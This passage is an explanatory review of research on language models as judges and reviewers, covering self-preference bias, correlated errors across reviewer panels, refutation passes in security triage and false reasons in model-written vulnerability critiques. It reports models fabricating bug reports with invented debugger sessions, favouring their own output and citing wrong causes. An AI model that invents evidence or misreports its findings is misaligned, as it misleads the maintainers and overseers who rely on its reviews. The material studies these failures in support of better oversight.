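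self-preference = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote it

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). Since every judge assigns the same eight ranks, models placed their own answers at about 3.4 on average, while the other judges placed them at about 4.7. Random rankings would produce an average preference of zero across the eight judges, so guessing can't explain the overall figure. The preference was about half as large on 200 simulated consultations with patients.

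However, the study compares each model's rankings with those of other models, not with doctors' rankings. A model that rates one treatment as best will recommend it and then rank that recommendation highly, and it may be right when the other seven models are wrong. The study shows that models agree with themselves more than other models agree with them, but it doesn't quite prove that the higher rankings were undeserved.

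In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to hold answer quality constant. They tested 20 models on answers to 100 everyday prompts, using only pairs of answers whose average scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by at most a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. A judge's choice counted only if it picked the same answer when the order was reversed. They then subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the judge picked a designated answer when other models had written both.

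Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answers in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured itself in Spiliopoulou and colleagues' test, and both newer Claude models did so in Ansari and colleagues' test. The methods differ, so this doesn't prove that the bias changed from one version to the next, but a result for one model is clearly a poor guide to its successors. The baseline also can't show whether a model favours its own answers because it wrote them or because they have qualities it favours in any answer. If LongCat rates detailed answers highly and also writes them, it will favour its own answers for their detail.

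Results from narrower tasks are just as mixed. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how safely models respond to children, had three leading models grade answers that included their own, and found no strong pattern of leniency towards any judge's own family. But in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges from Google's Gemma family overrated Gemma models on medical answers, and one small Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11 points, while Llama judges did not overrate Llama models. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), Koyama, Wada and colleagues had 12 models caption 4,500 images and score the captions, including their own. After adjusting for how generous each model was as a judge and how good it was as a writer, they found that all 12 favoured their own captions.

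### Why a model might prefer its own text

The simplest explanation for self-preference is that models favour familiar wording. A language model writes by choosing words to which it assigns high probability, so its own text is unusually predictable to it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) found that model judges gave predictable text higher ratings than people did. On this account, a model could prefer its own text without recognising it. It would also favour text from related models, since they assign high probability to similar phrases.

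Chen and colleagues tested the effect of wording by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same style. When DeepSeek made the answers more attractive to read, Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. A humorous style lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 8.4 to 5.9. Wording therefore seems to matter, but some preference remained, so content probably matters too.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested for self-preference without any model-written prose. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then rated their own and one another's choices. The choices still reflected each model's taste, and a simple classifier could identify the model from them about half the time, against 10% by chance. Seven of the ten models gave their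 own selections higher average scores. The researchers then adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. After these changes, models favoured their own selections by an average of 0.003 points on a seven-point scale. This supports the wording explanation, although individual judges varied a good deal around that average.

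The evidence that self-recognition causes this bias is weaker. Roytburg and colleagues repeated Panickssery's experiments on news summaries and found that, measured against their baseline, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had a negative preference for their own work. In Ansari and colleagues' study, telling judges which model wrote each answer reduced self-preference slightly, by about 0.09 places. If recognition caused the bias, naming the models should have increased self-preference.

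Chae and colleagues did find a clear effect from labels. Judges scored a selection about 0.4 points higher when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when it credited another language model, and the effect was the same whether or not the label was true. This effect doesn't explain why models favour their own work in blind tests, where they aren't told which work is theirs.

Shared training could explain family bias. Koyama and colleagues found that some related captioning models favoured one another, and tentatively link this to reused components and overlapping training data. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of shared training more directly by training Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same conversations. Llama's self-preference fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points and Qwen's from 2.1 to 1.1, probably because the two models had started to write alike. Both might still favour their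 common style over a third model's, so the training may have shifted self-preference towards family bias.

Finally, a model may prefer its own answer even when it is wrong. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with checkable answers and found that strong models mostly preferred their own answers because those answers were right. Undeserved preference persisted mainly on questions that the judge had got wrong. Roytburg and colleagues' results suggest that much of this preference comes from a general difficulty in judging those questions, since the judges often accepted other models' wrong answers too. Hiding the author or changing the style therefore won't help a reviewer that misunderstands the flaw, and another model may misunderstand it in the same way.

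### What reduces the bias

The most direct remedy is to use a judge from a different family than the writer. If that isn't possible, a panel of judges reduces the bias, though it would do so less if they all came from one family. If one of three judges moves its own answer up by 1.22 places and the other two are neutral, the answer moves up only about 0.4 places in the average. Koyama and colleagues combined several judges, weighting each one to match human scores, and this reduced the bias without making the scores less accurate.

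Hiding authors' names takes almost no effort and prevents the label effect that Chae and colleagues found, but Ansari and colleagues' judges favoured their own output even with the names hidden. Rewriting every report in one neutral style can also hide stylistic clues to authorship, but when Feng and colleagues restructured bug reports, the same model gave some of the flaws quite different severity scores. A rewrite can also change the finding itself, for example by dropping the words "as an administrator".

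The form of the question also affects the bias. Yang and colleagues had the more biased judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. In the study of Gemma and Llama judges, criteria that were easier to verify produced relatively little bias. For a security report, this suggests asking whether the attacker needs an account rather than whether the report is convincing. But a list of criteria does not eliminate self-preference, which Ansari and colleagues found both with and without one.

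Findings conflict on whether reasoning before answering reduces a judge's self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that long reasoning reduced undeserved self-preference. With Roytburg and colleagues' baseline, the benefit was inconsistent, and Qwen models often became more biased.

A team with enough expert labels can also estimate the bonus and subtract it, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest. This corrects comparisons between models, such as which one writes better reports. It does much less for a single report, because the average bonus doesn't show whether a particular verdict was wrong. *Breaking the Mirror* explores altering the judge's internal activations instead, but teams that use a commercial model through an online service normally can't access these.

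### What this implies for security reviews

A few studies come close to testing self-preference in security work. In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) had ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 choose defences against simulated attacks and rate one another's plans on a six-level scale. They then swapped the names, so that Claude, for example, rated ChatGPT's plan under the name Claude. Across 108 ratings, labelling a plan with the judge's own name made no difference on average. ChatGPT's ratings rose by 0.33 levels and Claude's by 0.11, while Gemini's and Grok's fell by 0.26 and 0.19. The swap tests the effect of a model's name rather than of familiar writing, and the plans were lists of security measures that contained hardly any prose.

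In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied how models judge code patches they have just written. The models tended to rate a flawed patch as safer or more correct when asked about it in the conversation where they had written it than when shown it in a new one. Simply telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference. The effect was strongest for a model's own patches and often vanished for patches by other models, so a test using only other models' patches could miss it.

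The remedy is to start a new conversation for the review, and Elastic and Anthropic already use separate processes. The Mythos scan of curl may have been more exposed to the problem, because the same session searched for the findings and confirmed them. However, a new session that didn't know curl's rules would probably have made the same mistakes.

Evidence on code is limited. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), GPT-4 slightly overrated the correctness of its own code compared with code from other models, but GPT-3.5 and three open models did not. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed vulnerable code they had written and flagged 70 of 89 cases. No other model reviewed the same code, so the 19 misses could reflect either leniency or flaws that any model would have overlooked.

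The effect of self-preference on a triage queue would depend on who writes the reports. If they all come from the reviewer's own model, a constant bonus effectively lowers the standard of proof and lets more invalid reports through. In a mixed queue, it also makes reports from other models and from people wait longer. People may be at a particular disadvantage. Ansari and colleagues cite a study in which judges preferred model-written medical answers to human ones, apparently because of their length and language. An experienced researcher's report of four terse lines and a working script could be marked down for similar reasons.

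Self-preference is probably weaker when the reviewer can run the reporter's steps, because the result doesn't depend on how the report is worded. It is probably stronger for severity ratings, which depend more on judgement. Both guesses are based on the general finding that verifiable criteria produce less bias, and nobody seems to have tested either on real reports.

A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could take 200 findings that maintainers have already accepted or rejected, have four models write up each one from the same facts, and then have each model review all 800 reports in new conversations. The four reports on each finding would have the same correct verdict, so differences in acceptance rates between writers could not come from differences in their findings. A model would show the kind of self-preference that matters in triage if it accepted its own reports on invalid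 findings more often than the other three did, and was not equally lenient towards theirs.

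## Does a second model give an independent opinion?

A second model's opinion is only partly independent, because models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. In one campaign, all ten model reviewers confirmed a reported flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, but a single test then showed the flaw did not exist.

Shared mistakes are a different problem from self-preference, because two models can make the same mistake without either favouring its own text or a related model's. Suppose two models review the photo album report from the first section. Both notice that the server checks whether a visitor has logged in, wrongly assume that this check also protects private albums, and reject the report.

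### How often do models make the same mistake?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' multiple-choice answers on two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's with 349 models and Stanford's Helm with 71. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard, compared with 12.7% for random choices, and 60% of the time on Helm, compared with 33%.

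The overlap in wrong answers was greater between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both missed.

Exam writers choose tempting wrong answers, which probably accounts for some of this. The measure also doesn't carry over to verdicts of valid or invalid, because each report has only one possible wrong verdict, so two mistaken reviewers always agree. The useful measure for triage is how often two reviewers are wrong about the same reports.

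Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that can answer it, called CAPA:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

This measure has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but the expected agreement is what two models of the given accuracy would reach if their mistakes were unrelated. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every answer. For yes-or-no verdicts, two reviewers that each judge 80% of reports correctly should agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. If they agree on 87%, their similarity is about 0.6.

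Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they compared only models from different developers. They also had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct solutions. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. This correlation averaged 0.84 before controlling for accuracy and ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges afterwards. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Kim and colleagues explain this pattern by noting that a judge that shares a model's mistake will mark the wrong answer as right.

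Newer models still share many errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mixture of general questions, the correlation averaged 0.53 for models from the same family and 0.46 for models from different families. On a harder set, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38. Choosing a model from another family therefore reduced the correlation only slightly. In a larger pool of 67 models, all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), though an error in the answer key would also look like a shared mistake.

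The correlation can be even higher in forecasting, which resembles risk assessment more closely than mathematics does. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. According to the paper, 0.1 to 0.3 is typical for human forecasters. None of these studies used vulnerability reports, so the correlation in triage is uncertain.

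### How many votes is a panel worth?

A standard approximation turns the correlation into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of reviewers and r is the average correlation between their errors, with each verdict scored 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which for n independent votes is 1/n of the variance of a single vote. If the errors are correlated, the variance falls only to (1 + (n − 1)r) / n of a single vote's. The effective number is the number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance.

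Five reviewers with a correlation of r = 0.6 are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5 independent votes. Doubling the panel to ten raises this only to 1.56. At that correlation, no panel of any size can exceed 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67 votes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between them was 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Their majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two other sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

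Kohli concludes that larger panels are poor value. That is fair, but a team without labelled examples wouldn't know which model to use instead, since Qwen3-32B was the best judge on the first set and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best on the second. A panel gives the team some protection against picking a bad judge.

The formula has a more serious limit. Chen proves that correlations between pairs of models can't determine how often a whole panel fails together. Suppose three reviewers assess 100 valid reports. Each wrongly rejects 20, and each pair has 10 of those rejections in common. That fixes r at 0.375 and the panel at 1.7 effective votes, but the mistakes could still fall in very different ways:

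| | Rejected by all three | Rejected by exactly two | Rejected by exactly one | Lost by majority vote | Lost if dismissal must be unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First panel | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Second panel | 10 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 10 |

On the first panel, majority voting loses more valid reports than any single reviewer would. A team can only find out which kind of panel it has by testing all the reviewers on the same labelled reports. Chen's real models were closer to the second kind. A statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 would fail together on about 2% of the mathematics problems, less than half the actual rate.

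### Is a fresh session enough, or does it take a different model?

The simplest way to get a second opinion is to ask the same model in a new session, as in Elastic's challenge stage and Anthropic's confirming pass. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. A review in a new session had an F1 score of 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the session that had produced the work. But it was not significantly better than a single review in the original session, which scored 27.1%, so the new session mainly avoided the lower score that came from reviewing twice in the same session.

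Song then added reviewers from other families in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which tested them on material written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus in new sessions found 64 of the 150 errors between them, while one such review and one by GPT-5.4 found 85. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the remaining difference could be chance, so the gain may have been due to GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than to diversity. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no advantage over Opus, and on code Opus had the highest F1.

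The scoring may also have favoured the mixed pair. Song's software matched reviews to the planted errors partly by Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the run that produced the main result were in English. The mixed pair still missed 65 errors.

Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, give the largest count of what models reject when they recheck their own security findings. They had 24 combinations of model and software scan a production codebase, then had each model recheck its findings in a separate session. The models rejected 1,232 reports. A later review judged 680 of them real, 541 false and 11 uncertain. Many of the real ones were duplicates of findings the model had kept. With duplicates removed, the rechecks lost 455 real problems and kept 3,979, a loss of about 10%. These counts include ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities.

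The same study shows a clearer benefit from using different models to search for flaws. The most productive model found 160 of the 265 confirmed vulnerabilities in two runs, and 38 were found by only one model. A team can pool several models' findings because only one model needs to find each flaw. Combining their verdicts on the same report is harder because someone has to decide which model to believe when they disagree.

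A small checker from another model family can remove false alarms. In *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection*, Wang (2026) had Qwen3-8B check the conclusions of three DeepSeek-V3 reviewers on 262 short test functions. The number of harmless functions marked vulnerable fell from 119 to 78 out of 130, and the system still caught all 132 flawed ones. But the DeepSeek reviewers had flagged almost everything, so there were many false alarms to remove. Wang also did not try a second DeepSeek model as the checker, so the result doesn't show that the change of family mattered.

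### What happens when the second reviewer has to refute the finding?

Some teams tell the second reviewer to disprove the finding instead of asking whether it is correct. At the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, this reviewer uses a different prompt and model from the first and can't report findings of its own. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) calls the arrangement far more effective than telling one agent to be careful, but gives no figures. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes a similar system, in which a finding becomes more credible if a second model tries to refute it and fails.

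How much more credible a finding should become after surviving a refuter depends on how many false findings the refuter would have stopped. The best-controlled evidence on checking security findings suggests that it can stop few. In *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, Moutesidis (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 attack a deliberately vulnerable practice website, and fixed the design and statistical tests before the first run. In ten runs, a model verifier checked each finding against its evidence before the system reported it, and another ten runs had no verifier. Median precision was 0.471 with the verifier and 0.353 without.

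A second experiment of 40 runs measured what the checks removed. The full system kept 76 of 81 real findings and stopped 14 of 62 false ones (22.6%). The share of findings that were real rose from 57% before the checks to 61% after them, so passing the checks was weak evidence that a finding was real. Moutesidis had aimed to show with 95% confidence that the system keeps at least 90% of real findings, but the result did not show this. In one case, the verifier rejected a genuine account takeover because the software had blacked out the part of the evidence that the verifier needed to quote. Claude models also supplied the labels, and a planned human check had not yet taken place.

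Other refutation passes removed far more. In *OpenAnt* (2026), a simulated attacker tried to exploit 376 suspected flaws, and the system kept 190. Automated tests then confirmed 144 of those. The tests are good evidence about the findings that survived, but they can't show how many of the 186 rejected ones were real.

*ABSENTIA* (2026), a system that looks for missing permission checks, reported a third fewer findings after adding a refutation step, while the number of known flaws it found changed by only one. Precision rose from 40.5% to 50.8% according to a model that checked the results. But when a security reviewer judged a sample without seeing the model's answers, precision differed by only one percentage point between the two versions, compared with seven points using the model's verdicts on the same sample, so the drop in findings is better supported than the gain in precision.

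A reviewer can also dismiss many real flaws of the same type. In *Sifting the Noise* (2026), an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed 1,411 scanner alerts that pointed to real flaws and dismissed 314 of them (22%). It dismissed fewer than 3% of the flaws that let attackers inject commands, database queries or scripts, where the path of the attacker's input is visible in the code. It dismissed a much larger share of the types with a less obvious path, and it sometimes assumed protections that did not exist. A second reviewer with the same weaknesses would probably dismiss many of the same flaws.

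The number of valid reports lost also depends on how the team combines the verdicts. Suppose two reviewers each wrongly reject 20 of 100 valid reports, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. Both will reject about 14 of the same reports, compared with 4 if their errors were independent. A team that dismisses a report only when both reviewers reject it loses those 14. If either reviewer can dismiss a report alone, as in a refutation pass, the team loses about 26.

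### When every reviewer agrees

The false OpenSSL finding comes from *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026), an account of a month-long search for flaws with teams of model reviewers. The supposed flaw was a padding oracle, in which an attacker sends altered messages and learns something about the secret contents from differences in the program's responses. Ten dedicated reviewers, including a stronger model acting as arbiter, confirmed it. All ten assumed that a message with valid padding would give the program the real key. That is true of the original message, but an altered message with valid padding gives a wrong key, which fails the next check and produces the same response as invalid padding. A separate session compiled OpenSSL, tried the attack and got identical responses.

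The ten confirmations were weak evidence here because they all depended on one assumption. Agreement is strong evidence only if the reviewers would probably have disagreed had the finding been false. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 questions and right on 90.9% of them. If judges of the same accuracy had made independent errors, they would have been right on about 99.99%. Asking one model the same question repeatedly has the same weakness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) studied repeated answers to science and mathematics questions. On one set of graduate-level science questions, the answers were highly consistent in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Ding also found that models from different developers shared confident errors more often than chance would predict.

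Unanimous rejection can be just as misleading. Agarwal's reviewers all dismissed a flaw in lcms2, a colour management library, because they believed an attacker would have to deliver a file of at least 174 megabytes. Another agent, told to look for ways to make the attack work, found a 4.8-kilobyte file that triggered it. The flaw is now listed as CVE-2026-41254.

Overall, the reviewers rejected about 79% of roughly 171 candidates. Most of the reviewers were Claude models, and a final critic from another model family removed about five candidates that had passed their review. In one project, that critic also found errors in 3 of 19 fixes that the Claude reviewers had approved, and three bugs they had missed. Agarwal did not repeat the search with any of the stages left out, so it isn't clear how much of the critic's contribution came from using a different model family and how much from taking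 another fresh look at the code.

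## Are the reasons a model gives in a critique true?

A model can correctly call code vulnerable and still be wrong about why. Anyone who uses that explanation to fix the code may change the wrong line. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on real vulnerabilities and found that 30% of their correct verdicts were based on the wrong cause. Newer models have explained simple bugs in short programs almost perfectly, but their explanations of real security flaws still contain many errors.

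### One review, three questions

Suppose the invented photo program uses this function to show an album:

```
show_album(number):
    user = require_login()
    return pictures_in(number)
```

A model reviewer calls the function vulnerable and gives this reason: "It never checks whether the visitor has logged in, so anyone on the internet can open a private album."

The verdict is right, because any user can open anyone else's album, but the reason given for it is false. The function does require a login; it just doesn't check whether the user is allowed to see that album. A maintainer who trusted the explanation might add a second login check and close the report with the flaw still in place. The false reason would also inflate the flaw's severity score, because it implies that an attacker needs no account.

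Now suppose the function that deletes albums has the same gap, and the review doesn't mention it. A reader judging the review has to check whether the verdict is right, whether the stated reasons are true and whether anything important is missing. Here the review has the right verdict, a false reason and a serious omission, but it would get full marks on a test that scores only verdicts.

### A debugger session that never happened

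A false reason can come with false evidence. In his October slides, Stenberg analyzes one of the fabricated reports that curl received. The report described a flaw in a function that does not exist and a crash that does not happen. It also included a made-up session from gdb, a debugger used to pause and inspect a running program, and made-up values for the processor's registers, which hold the data in use at that moment.

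Such a listing used to be fairly good evidence, because the easiest way to get one was to run the program and watch it fail. A language model can write one without running anything. A reader who checks only whether the report is consistent may find no fault in it, although searching the code for the function's name would show in seconds that the function doesn't exist. An invented session about a real function would take longer to disprove, because someone would have to build the program and try to reproduce the crash.

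### From self-critique to CriticGPT

Researchers began studying model-written critiques because they were concerned that people would become unable to judge models' work unaided. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to point out flaws in summaries of short texts. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game.

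People who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. The researchers also had people write misleading summaries, and the critiques helped readers find the intended flaws 50% more often. Assisted readers accepted about as many flaws from the models as unaided readers found in total, and added only about half as many of their own. They may have added fewer because the models had already listed the obvious ones, but they may also have searched less.

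Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could recognise a flawed answer with how well they could state the flaw. They found no clear sign that the gap between the two abilities was smaller in larger models, and concluded that models may have relevant knowledge that they don't put into their critiques. If so, the fact that a critique doesn't mention a flaw is weak evidence that the flaw isn't there.

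Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, to criticise programs written by ChatGPT. Contractors added subtle bugs to the programs and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered program. The team used these rankings to train a model to predict which critiques people would prefer, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model scored highly.

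Planting the bugs made the critiques easier to check. People struggle to verify an obscure claim about unfamiliar code, but they can easily tell whether a critique mentions a bug they inserted themselves.

CriticGPT and ChatGPT, which lacked CriticGPT's special training, both caught many more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code by hand. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. When the bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes rather than planted ones, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. In one security example, ChatGPT had tried to restrict a program to files in a folder called /safedir by checking that the path began with that name. CriticGPT correctly objected that a path in another folder, such as /safedir2, would also pass.

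CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. Contractors who edited a CriticGPT critique wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews contained fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT's own, but more than unaided reviews. They often deleted the model's comments, but added their own less often.

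McAleese and colleagues then ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that one person had rated flawless. Where CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reread the answer along with the critique, and in 24% of these cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person reread answers rated flawless without seeing critiques, the figure was 6%. CriticGPT had already picked out the suspicious answers, so the difference doesn't measure the benefit of reading a critique. Some readers may also have accepted false complaints, since these answers had no planted bugs to check the complaints against.

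### What has changed since 2024

CriticGPT worked on short pieces of code and could not open other files or run anything, but OpenAI's later reviewer can do both. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the whole codebase and could run code. Further training on code review improved it again.

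OpenAI also chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false comments, because programmers stop using a noisy reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A critique can be mostly true and still waste its reader's time, as the curl team found with accurate reports of trivial bugs. In an invented example, a comment is 80% likely to be right, takes ten minutes to check and wastes another twenty if it is wrong. If acting on it saves two hours of later work, its value is 0.8 × 120 − 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 82 minutes, but if it saves only five minutes, the value is 0.8 × 5 − 10 − 0.2 × 20 = −10 minutes.

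Programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. That is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how many comments were true, because some programmers will follow a false comment if the change looks harmless or ignore a true one if the problem is minor.

### Right verdicts, wrong causes

In a harder test, Lu and colleagues gave each model 114 real vulnerabilities and the fixed version of each, along with related code from the same project. The models had to give a verdict and a root cause each time. GPT-5 then compared that cause with one that human experts had verified. Of 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with a cause that didn't match.

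The figure probably understates the share of correct "vulnerable" verdicts that give a wrong cause, because the 2,394 also include correct verdicts that a fixed version was safe, and the scoring required no matching cause for those. But experts who checked 400 of GPT-5's comparisons disagreed with 9% of its mismatches and 1.5% of its matches, so some of the 725 causes were probably acceptable.

In the paper's opening example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified a function as vulnerable. The flaw was in a call to strncpy, which copies text, and it could make the program read memory it shouldn't. The model attributed the vulnerability to a call to sprintf instead and described the use of strncpy as "good practice". A programmer who relied on this explanation would probably rewrite the sprintf line and leave the flaw in place.

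The researchers sorted the errors into 12 types. Models often ignored evidence against their conclusion, such as a check already in the code, or misread the logic inside a single function. They invented variables or function calls less often, and stronger models tended to do so less. The fabricated curl report is therefore an extreme case. A typical false explanation misdescribes real code, which makes it harder to spot.

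Even a correct explanation can depend on superficial features of the code. Lu and colleagues rewrote 100 small test programs without changing their behavior, for example by renaming variables and adding code that never runs. With a basic prompt, the models' average F1 score for finding the right cause fell from about 0.53 to 0.27.

All ten models are now old, but newer ones have similar problems. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) had two security experts read explanations by GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and the smaller Gemma 4. The explanations covered code with 64 real *use-after-free* flaws, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, and the fixed versions of that code. The models' verdicts were right 46% to 60% of the time, and they correctly identified the type of flaw in 3% to 16% of the vulnerable functions. Between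 19% and 34% of their answers relied on claims that nobody could verify from the code provided, such as how another function behaves.

Claude Sonnet 5 also made claims about outside facts, such as known vulnerabilities, in 44% of its answers, and 61% of those claims were wrong. For one function from the Linux kernel, it cited a real catalogue entry for a different kind of flaw and called both the vulnerable and the fixed version unsafe. According to the paper's abstract, about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but in the detailed results the only figure near 60% is the share of claims about outside facts that were wrong.

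### Can another model spot the false reason?

Hu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a function that removes an entry from a cache, a store of recently used data. The function takes the entry out of an index, releases its memory, and then writes its name to a log. The last step is the flaw, because it reads the name after the memory has been released. An outdated comment suggests that the first step already removes the entry itself. The model relied on the comment and identified the wrong line as the flaw. A second model, which judged the explanation, made the same mistake and approved it.

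The researchers built a checker called VERA to catch such errors. It has the model fill in a record rather than write freely. The record lists the variables involved, each operation that allocates, releases or uses memory, the path on which it happens, and the verdict. Ordinary software then compares most of the entries with the code and with one another, and a model checks the rest.

They compared VERA with two kinds of model judge that read ordinary written explanations. One had general instructions, and the other had a list of error types to look for. The table shows how often each flagged an error. The ranges cover GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large as judges.

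| Type of error | VERA | General judge | Judge with a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or invented variables and operations | 59% | 4% | 29–64% |
| Use of a path that the analysis never defined | 17% | 3% | 11–70% |
| Missing step | 26% | 10–11% | 76–97% |
| Wrong change in the state of memory | 42% | 5–6% | 13–66% |
| Verdict inconsistent with the analysis | 65% | 0% | 0–5% |

The general judge found no fault in 86.8% of the cases where VERA found one. The judge with a list flagged some kinds of error much more often than VERA but missed nearly all the inconsistent verdicts.

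These figures probably make the general judge look worse than it was. It read a free-form explanation, while VERA checked a separate record for the same code, so some errors may have appeared only in the record. Leaving an operation out of the record is also less serious than inventing one. But the judge also missed some plain contradictions. In one case it found nothing wrong, although Claude Sonnet 5 had noted in the record that a pointer was empty, used it in the next step and still marked the code as free of that mistake.

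VERA also misses some errors. When the researchers planted errors in the records, it caught every contradictory verdict, but with two of the three judge models it caught only 20% to 55% of the unsupported assumptions.

VERA found errors in the reasons for correct verdicts about as often as in the reasons for wrong ones, with a difference of at most five percentage points for any type of error. If the verdicts were close to guesses, as they were in the experts' audit, many of the correct ones were right by chance, which would help explain the similar rates.

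*Evaluating LLM Judges in Cybersecurity Script Analysis*, a study presented at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, had experts assess how models judge *script analyses*, which describe what a small program does and whether it is malicious. The researchers collected more than 1,000 clean and malicious scripts with summaries by experts. One model wrote its own summaries, and several others judged them against the experts' versions, which is easier than checking an explanation of a new finding. The researchers then assessed those judgements by hand and examined how self-preference and prompt wording affected the quality of the judgements.

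In *AutoMalDesc* (2025), people compared script summaries by two versions of a model and preferred the first version's. Three of six model judges agreed, while GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet clearly preferred the second's. The summaries were nearly always factually accurate, so the judges probably disagreed about qualities such as coverage and terminology. A judge's general score for a security analysis can therefore be a poor measure of whether the analysis makes true claims.

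Checking only whether a model's review comment has a basis in the code seems to work better. *HalluJudge* (2026) does this, and on projects at the software company Atlassian it reached an F1 score of 0.85 at an average cost of $0.009. Its assessments matched developers' preferences 67% of the time. Some of the mismatch is to be expected, because a comment can describe the code correctly and still be useless.

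### Short programs, better explanations

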